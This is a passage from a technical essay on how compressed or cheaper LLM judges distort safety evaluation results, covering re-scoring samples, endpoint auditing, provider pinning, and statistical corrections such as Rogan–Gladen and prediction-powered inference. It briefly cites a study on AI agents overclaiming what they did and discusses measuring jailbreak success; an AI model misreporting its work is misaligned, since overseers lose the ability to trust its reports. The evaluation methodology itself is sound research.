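The study also shows that equivalent averages can hide changes in behaviour. In one combination that passed, the share of tool calls naming a tool the agent did not have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. The success rate hardly moved because the benchmark allows ten failed calls per run. When Jang and colleagues recalculated success with only two failures allowed, the gap between the 4-bit and 16-bit agents grew from 1.3 to 16.7 points. For a judge that outputs scores, the corresponding precaution is to compare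 the scores as well as the verdicts. A compressed copy whose scores have all moved towards the cut-off may pass the comparison on easy replies and fail it on a harder set.

### Choosing which replies to re-score

Running the original judge on every reply may defeat the purpose of compressing it, but the evaluator can run the compressed judge on everything and the original on a sample. Verdicts are most likely to flip on replies close to the cut-off and replies on which two compressed judges disagree, so the original's verdicts on these are the most informative. A sample with too many of them overstates how often verdicts change, unless each group is weighted by its share of all replies.

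Suppose the cheap judge has scored 10,000 replies, of which 1,000 are close calls. The original re-scores 500 of the close calls and 300 of the others:

| Group | All replies | Re-scored | Flips | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close calls | 1,000 | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| Clear cases | 9,000 | 300 | 3 | 1% |

The raw churn is 103 out of 800, or 12.9%. The weighted churn is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 1% = 2.9%, less than a quarter of the raw figure. The net shift must be calculated with the same weights.

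Close calls can also be oversampled too heavily. Each clear case in this sample stands for 30 replies, so one or two unexpected flips among them can noticeably change the estimate. The standard error of the shift is about 0.56 points, only slightly below the 0.60 points from a plain random sample of 800. Kaya's human labels had the same weakness.

A better rule is to sample each group in proportion to its size times the square root of its churn. Here, about a third of the sample would be close calls and two thirds clear cases, which lowers the standard error to about 0.48 points. The clear cases get the larger share because there are so many of them that even rare flips matter.

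### The "Skewed Score" model

An evaluator with several judges, several subject models and some human grades can estimate all the effects together. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, describe a way to do this. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. Their model is a regression that explains each grade by who gave it and what was graded. For a judge that outputs "harmful" or "safe", a version of it would be

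log-odds of "harmful" = b₀ + b₁(grader) + b₂(subject model) + b₃(grader, subject model)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of a "harmful" verdict to the chance of a "safe" one. The grader term measures how strict each grader is overall, and the subject-model term measures how harmful each model's replies are. The combined term measures differential error, which is when a grader is unusually strict or lenient towards one subject model. Further terms can account for reply length or the individual question. To audit compression, the evaluator enters the original judge and its compressed copy as two graders.

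The method is Bayesian, so each effect comes with a credible interval, which is a range of plausible values. Dubois and colleagues demonstrate it on simulated grades from 1 to 10. In one example, an automated grader and a person both grade answers from two models. The automated grader turns out to be stricter than the person, and model A better than model B. Both intervals exclude zero. In another, two automated graders each seem to favour the model from their own family, but the intervals partly overlap, so Dubois and colleagues call for more data.

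The regression can also explain why graders disagree. In a third example, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement among several graders, was below zero, meaning the graders agreed less than would be expected by chance. After the researchers adjusted for each grader's general strictness, agreement rose substantially. Most of the disagreement had therefore come from some graders being consistently stricter than others, which is much easier to correct than random error.

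Dubois and colleagues also suggest a form of equivalence test, in which the whole credible interval must lie within a range of effects too small to matter. The common default for that range is ±0.18 in log-odds. Safety evaluators should be careful with this default. In the two-grader example, the coefficient is half the difference between the graders, so they could pass as equivalent even if one reported 20% harmful replies and the other 26%. Evaluators can avoid this by converting the result to percentage points and choosing a tolerance that suits the decision.

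### Compression the evaluator doesn't know about

An evaluator who uses a hosted open-weight model as a judge may not know whether it is compressed. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) counted 23 companies that offered DeepSeek-V3/R1 in late 2025. Each company's hosted copy, called an endpoint, may run at a different precision.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for this. The auditor sends the same prompts to the endpoint and to a trusted copy of the published weights, and collects about ten replies to each prompt from both. The test then counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt match, and calculates

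distance = match within reference + match within endpoint − 2 × match between them

If the two sources run the same model, replies from different sources match each other as well as replies from the same source do, so the distance is close to zero. The auditor repeats the calculation with two sets of replies from the reference to learn how large the distance gets by chance.

In simulations, the test detected altered models, such as quantized or watermarked ones, with a median success rate of 77.4%. Gao, Liang and Guestrin applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models in summer 2024, at less than a dollar per audit, and flagged 11. Some of these differed from Meta's published weights as much as an entirely different model would.

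Later tests reduced the cost or the access required:

- Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, request a single token and track its average log probability over time. This costs about a thousandth as much as earlier methods and can detect one step of further training, but it works only if the endpoint returns probabilities.
- Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask the endpoint for random numbers or strings and look for each model's characteristic habits. They compared 15 pairs of companies that offered the same model and found differences in 14.
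- Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, compared seven endpoints for a DeepSeek model with the official one. A second check of the official endpoint passed, and all six from other companies failed.

Small changes can still escape detection. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compared three tests on three models, and for two of the models, no test reliably detected the 8-bit copies. These misses matter less because 8-bit storage usually changes few single-label verdicts.

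The more important problem for evaluators is that these tests can detect a difference without showing what differs or whether it matters. Wu and colleagues could not tell whether precision, software or a different set of weights had caused the failures, and the size of the deviation had little relation to accuracy on a hard science test. If 14 of 15 pairs differ, a failed test is weak evidence about a judge's verdicts.

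A public ranking has similar limits. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* describes how the company reports each endpoint's score as a percentage of the score from its own deployment of the same model, with confidence intervals. But the tests cover tool use, hard reasoning and recall from long documents, and each result reflects the endpoint only at the time it was tested.

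The audit itself is probably the most direct check for a judge. The evaluator runs the published weights once on rented hardware, stores the verdicts on a fixed set of replies, and sends the same replies to the endpoint at the start and end of each study.

### Pinning and recording the provider

A change of provider has already undermined one published safety finding. A 2025 paper by Arun Jose reported that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 often wrote reasoning that people could not follow. Jose used the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to several hosting companies, and Targon handled his. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), by the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist, repeated the experiment with Novita, another host. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and the share of very illegible answers (7 or higher) fell from 20% to zero. The model also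 answered more questions correctly.

Both companies apparently used 8-bit weights, so a precision label would not have revealed the difference. Jose accepted that poor hosting had contaminated his results. The poor hosting affected the subject model in this case, but it can affect a hosted judge in the same way.

The post *Not pinning your OpenRouter provider might invalidate your…* (2026) recommends that researchers choose one provider, prevent OpenRouter from switching to another, and record which one answered. A larger sample does not solve the problem, because the routing isn't random. If one company handles the baseline on Monday and another handles the experiment on Tuesday, the difference between the providers looks like an effect of the experiment. Paying more doesn't guarantee quality either. The most expensive endpoint for one Llama model used 8-bit weights, while a cheaper one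 used the original 16-bit weights.

The post also reports that 31 of 32 research codebases used OpenRouter unsafely. As a commenter pointed out, an AI system produced that number and the post's author only spot-checked it. It therefore deserves little weight, but the advice doesn't depend on it.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) sets a good example. It ran DeepSeek and Qwen models through two fixed providers each, disabled provider switching, and checked the recorded provider for all 200 runs. It also reported the results for each provider separately, so readers can see how much the choice of provider matters.

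A pinned provider can still change its software or weights, and a model's developer may change which model a name refers to. For example, an auto-updated Gemini alias always points to the latest stable model, according to Google documentation quoted in *Silent Updates* (2026). *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) therefore recommends recording the access date, the exact model identifier, the generation settings, and whether the result held up after an update. Evaluators who need certainty can rent graphics processors and run the judge themselves.

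### Agreement with a judge is not agreement with people

All of these checks compare one model with another, so a copy that repeats the original's mistakes, as a distilled judge can, may still pass them.

Two judges may agree because neither responds to changes that matter. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* tested seven judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. The judges kept the same verdict after 94.5% of edits that should not have affected it, such as a change of tone. But they changed it after only 31.9% of edits that human annotators had confirmed should affect it, such as removing a hedge. A judge that always outputs "safe" would be perfectly stable on the first kind of edit, so stability needs to be reported together with sensitivity to the second kind.

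The audit could also include edited replies. The evaluator takes some harmful replies, removes the one step that makes the instructions work, and has people confirm that the correct verdict has changed. If the original judge changes its verdict more often than the copy does, compression has made the copy less sensitive to such edits, even if churn on ordinary replies is low.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) measured how much judges' agreement with each other differs from their agreement with people. In one part of the study, five large judge models and three people graded 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The table shows the average correlation between two graders.

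| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Made-up content | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Meets the task's requirements | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

On the first two criteria, judges agreed with each other about as well as people did, but agreement between a judge and a person was only 58% and 66% of the agreement between two people. The judges seem to share a standard that differs from the human one. Averaging more judges did not help, because the average moved towards their shared standard.

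The third criterion, which has verifiable requirements, did much better, at 88% of the human level. The study did not test safety verdicts, but they probably vary in the same way. A large judge is a reasonable reference for a compressed one when the question is whether a reply contains a working password-stealing script, because that is close to a checkable fact. But whether advice to someone in crisis is responsible is a matter of judgement, so a compressed judge that matches the original perfectly may still differ widely from human verdicts.

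## Correcting safety estimates with human labels

An evaluator can get the right harm rate even from a judge that often disagrees with people, by correcting for how often it errs in each direction. The correction requires human labels on a sample of the replies, usually a few hundred, and one of two formulas. After compressing the judge, the evaluator can reuse those labels by running the new judge on the same replies, as Fiedler notes.

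### Solving for the true rate

Collecting the terms with p in the observed-rate formula from the second section gives

observed rate = p × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for p gives

p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee and colleagues apply it to language-model judges. The small judge in the two-model example (sensitivity 0.75, specificity 0.95) gave rates of 19% for A and 12% for B. The correction changes these to 0.14 / 0.70 = 20% for A and 0.07 / 0.70 = 10% for B, the true rates.

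*A Coin Flip for Safety* used a simpler correction, multiplying the reported rate by the share of flags that are correct, which would reduce A's 19% to 15%. This removes the false alarms but leaves out the harm the judge missed.

The Rogan–Gladen correction magnifies any mistake in the error rates because it divides by Youden's J. The evaluator in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), an ensemble of judges, misses 16.4% of hazardous replies and flags 37.9% of safe ones, so J is only 0.46. A system with a true harm rate of 10% would score about 42% before correction. If the real false-alarm rate were one point lower than measured, the corrected rate would be off by about two points. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* warns against reading its absolute rates as precise and grades systems against a fixed reference instead.

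The correction fails if the judge flags nothing, because the numerator is then zero or negative, and so is the corrected rate. *Catching One in Five* describes a batch in which the judge reported no failures but people confirmed 23.

### Separate error rates for each subject model

With differential error, the judge had a sensitivity of 0.40 on A and 0.90 on B, and it reported harmful-reply rates of 12% and 13.5%. If the evaluator pools the labels from both models, the judge's sensitivity is 0.57, because it caught 170 of the 300 harmful replies. The correction then gives about 13.5% for A and 16.5% for B, which keeps the models in the wrong order and doubles the false gap. Correcting each model's rate with the judge's sensitivity on that model gives 0.07 / 0.35 = 20% for A and 0.085 / 0.85 = 10% for B.

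In Fiedler's biology test, the judge had wrongly put Gemma 12.7 points behind Qwen, and correcting both models with one set of error rates also widened that gap, to 33 points. Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident mistake but gave a 95% interval from −64 to +53 points, because J was only about 0.09 on Gemma's answers.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each subject model and treating a clear difference as a reason not to share error rates between them. The lack of a clear difference isn't enough to justify sharing. On mathematics questions, the two models' J values were compatible and the models were practically tied, but correcting both with shared error rates still put Gemma 9 points behind.

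Error rates can also depend on the type of harm. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked its judge against 600 human labels and found that it missed 33% of successful jailbreaks in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity. A correction averaged over both fields would understate harm for a model whose successful jailbreaks are mostly in biology.

For two of its four models, the leaderboard balanced the labelled sample between replies the judge had flagged and replies it had passed. As with the oversampled close calls in the previous section, the evaluator has to weight each group by its real size. On model A, the small judge flags 190 of 1,000 replies, 150 of them harmful, and passes 810, 50 of them harmful. In an unweighted sample of 100 from each group, its sensitivity would appear to be 0.93 and its specificity 0.82. Using those values, the correction would turn the 19% of replies flagged into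 an estimate that 0.9% are harmful, when the actual share is 20%.

### Prediction-powered inference

The other method doesn't need sensitivity or specificity. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures the judge's average error directly and subtracts it:

estimate = judge's average on the unlabelled replies − average of (judge − human) on the labelled replies

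Suppose the small judge flags 19% of 10,000 replies from A, and people label another 200 chosen at random. They find 42 harmful replies (21%). The judge flags 37 of the 200 (18.5%), missing 11 harmful replies and wrongly flagging 6 safe ones. Its average error is −2.5 points, so the corrected estimate is 19 + 2.5 = 21.5%. The standard error is about 2.1 points, compared with 2.9 for the 200 labels alone.

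The variance of the estimate has two parts. The first is the variance of the judge's verdicts divided by the number of unlabelled replies, which an evaluator can easily shrink by judging more replies. The second, which is usually larger, is the variance of the judge's errors divided by the number of human labels. A judge that errs rarely, or nearly always in the same direction, therefore needs fewer labels.

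A refined version called PPI++ decides how much to rely on the judge:

estimate = human average on the labelled replies + λ × (judge's average on the unlabelled replies − its average on the labelled ones)

This is ordinary PPI when λ = 1. Setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge's labels, which is the right choice when those labels are random. The best λ for the small judge is about 0.7.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the variance of each method and proves that ordinary PPI always beats the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect. The table applies these formulas to a subject model with a true harm rate of 20%, where the judge scores 10,000 replies besides the ones humans label. It shows how many randomly chosen replies humans must label to reach a standard error of 2 percentage points. Without the judge, they would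 have to label 400.

| Judge (sensitivity / specificity) | Rogan–Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor (0.40 / 0.95) | 2,240 | 390 | 330 |
| Small judge (0.75 / 0.95) | 420 | 230 | 200 |
| Its full-precision original (0.90 / 0.95) | 210 | 160 | 130 |
| Nearly perfect (0.98 / 0.99) | 30 | 30 | 30 |

In this example, PPI++ requires about 70 more human labels when the judge is compressed. With the Rogan–Gladen correction, using the small judge is slightly worse than using no judge.

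### Tests with language-model judges

Most tests of both methods have used human votes on chat answers rather than safety labels. Lee and colleagues estimated the win rates of six chat models, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and human votes on 10% of the comparisons. The raw rates were inaccurate for all six models. The Rogan–Gladen correction brought the average error close to zero, and its 95% intervals contained the true rate in 95 to 99% of trials.

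None of the seven judges they tested on this data was accurate enough for the correction to beat simply counting the human labels, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. A judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 0.85 on both, even when the true rate is 50%, the most favourable case. At 0.90, the correction only helps for true rates between 17% and 83%, which excludes many safety results.

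Chen and colleagues compared the methods on Claude Opus 4's win rates against three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and about 40 to 50 human votes per pair. In three of the six judge-opponent combinations, the interval around the raw win rate never contained the true rate. PPI++'s 90% intervals contained it about 90% of the time and were 27 to 30 points wide, while the Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide. The human votes alone would give an interval of roughly 24 to 26 points, so using these judges apparently did not reduce the number of human labels needed. The judges' J was between 0.14 and 0.46, too low for any method to gain much from their verdicts.

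The Rogan–Gladen correction has one advantage over PPI when an evaluator reuses old labels. Suppose the labelled replies came from an older model with a harm rate of 50%. The small judge's average error on those replies is −10 points, so PPI would add 10 points to A's 19%, giving 29%. The Rogan–Gladen correction still gives 20%, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. Lee and colleagues confirmed this advantage in simulations. Assuming that sensitivity and specificity stay the same for a new subject model is risky, for the reasons above, so fresh random labels with PPI++ seem the better default.

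Even corrected estimates can be wrong. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points instead of the true 4.8, and most of its intervals excluded the true value. The method is unbiased over many random samples, so an unlucky set of labels may explain the error.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the approach to leaderboard rankings. Judge verdicts narrowed the range of ranks each model could hold, but reliable ranks still required continued sampling of human feedback.

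### The limit on saved labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, asked how much any such correction could save. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. With unlimited free verdicts, each human label becomes worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels without a judge. Tuned PPI reaches this limit, and they prove that no other unbiased method can do better under the same conditions.

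They also prove that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge agrees with people at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task. Such a judge can therefore at best halve the number of human labels needed.

In a safety test, success means a safe reply, so the limit applies whenever the judge's error rate is at least as high as the model's harm rate. It doesn't apply to Model A, because the small judge errs on 9% of A's replies and A's harm rate is 20%, though the saving is still only about half. For a well-defended model that gives harmful replies to 0.5% of prompts, the limit applies unless the judge is right more than 99.5% of the time.

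Small judges that evaluate frontier models will often fall far short of even the factor of two. At a harm rate of 0.5%, the compressed small judge would save about 5% of the human labels, and its full-precision original about 7%. Compression hardly matters in that case because neither version can replace many labels.

High agreement with people isn't enough by itself. A judge that calls every reply from this model safe agrees with people 99.5% of the time, but its labels carry no information. More generally, Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 95% agreement can still overestimate or underestimate the rate by 5 percentage points.

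In the paper's tests on a multiple-choice exam and on chat answers, the best possible factor stayed below two, often well below, except when the strongest models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts raised the factor somewhat. It slightly exceeded two when Llama 3.1 405B judged Llama 3 70B, which was about 5 points less accurate.

The proof assumes that the evaluator randomly picks which replies to label and estimates the judge's error separately for each subject model. It also allows larger savings if the judge is better than the model. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could raise the factor to at most four. A judge may be better where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or where there is enough data to train a specialised judge.

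Uneven sampling is probably the most useful way around the limit for rare harm. In the 0.5% example, the small judge flags about 5% of the replies, and 7% of those are harmful, compared with about 0.13% of the rest. If the evaluator spends 28% of the labels on flagged replies and weights the two groups correctly, they need fewer than half as many labels as a plain random sample would require for the same precision. But 1,000 labels split this way would include only about one harmful reply that the judge passed, so the estimate of missed harm would still be rough.

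Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, report a saving of more than half. They estimated GPT-4's win rate over Claude 2.1, with Gemma 3 4B as the cheap judge and the majority of ten Gemini 1.5 Flash votes as the expensive one. For an error of 5 points, their method needed about 40% of the budget required by the expensive judge alone. This doesn't contradict Dorner and colleagues, because the small model was trained specifically to predict Gemini's verdicts and the method sent uncertain items to the expensive judge more often. The reference verdicts also came from a model, so the result doesn't measure savings in human labels.

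### Three ways to spend the budget

An evaluator can run a large judge on every reply, add human labels to a small judge, or use a small judge and send the replies it scores with low confidence to a large one. The table below compares these options for 10,000 replies from model A, whose true harm rate is 20%. It uses the price of Claude Haiku 5.5 for the small judge and Claude Fable 5.2 for the large one, under the assumptions in the first section. The error rates are the invented ones from the table above. A human label costs $5, the illustrative figure in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026), but labels from experts in biology or weapons would cost much more.

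| Plan | Cost | Reported rate | Standard error | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large judge on everything | $120 | 22% | 0.4 points | The large judge's bias, including any differential error |
| Small judge, 200 human labels, PPI++ | $1,000 | 20% on average | 2.0 points | Chance, and mistakes by the human labellers |
| Small judge, 1,000 uncertain replies to the large judge | $14 | 19 to 22% | 0.4 points | The large judge's bias, plus the small judge's confident mistakes |

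The plans without human labels look precise because the standard error leaves out the bias. Human labels remove the bias, but the evaluator has to buy them for every subject model. With 200 labels per model, the uncertainty in the gap between two models is 2.8 points, so only gaps above about 5.5 points are clear.

Once an evaluator pays for labels, a cheap judge may be a false economy. The large judge needs only about 130 labels for the same precision, which brings the total to around $800, or $200 less than with the small judge. Angelopoulos and colleagues derive the best mix from the prices and the judge's error rate:

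share to label = √[(cost per verdict / cost per label) × E / (V − E)]

where E is the judge's error rate and V is the variance of the human labels (0.16 at a harm rate of 20%). On these figures, an evaluator should buy one label for every 160 verdicts from the small judge, or one for every 26 from the large one. If E is close to V or above it, the formula recommends labelling everything by hand.

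Passing upward the replies that the small judge is uncertain about costs the least, and it recovered most of the lost accuracy in Shewale and colleagues' test with reward models. But it depends on the small judge being uncertain when it is wrong. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) found that Mistral-7B's stated probabilities differed from its rate of agreement with people by 37 percentage points on average. Prompting it five times with examples from different annotators and averaging the results cut this to 7.5 points.

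They then used 500 human-labelled comparisons to set how confident each judge must be for its verdict to count. On summaries, the chain of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 met its target of 90% agreement with people in 91% of trials. The two cheaper judges handled more than half of the comparisons that received a verdict. But 44% of all comparisons received no verdict, because even GPT-4 wasn't confident enough. In a safety test, the replies without a verdict would probably be the borderline ones, and leaving them out would bias the harm rate.

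Angelopoulos and colleagues avoid this problem by giving every reply some chance of being sent to the large judge, even when the small judge is confident. If a reply had a 5% chance of being checked, its correction counts 20 times. This gives an unbiased estimate of the large judge's rate, but an evaluator who wants the human rate still needs human labels. The large judge also can't correct mistakes it shares with the small one, just as a jury can't correct errors its members share.

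Human labels also have limits. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, the labellers had experience attacking models but no expertise in the subjects of the requests. For technical requests, they counted a jailbreak as successful if the reply was specific and consistent enough for an expert to assess its accuracy. A jailbreak success rate corrected with those labels therefore measures how often a model gives plausible dangerous instructions, some of which might not work.
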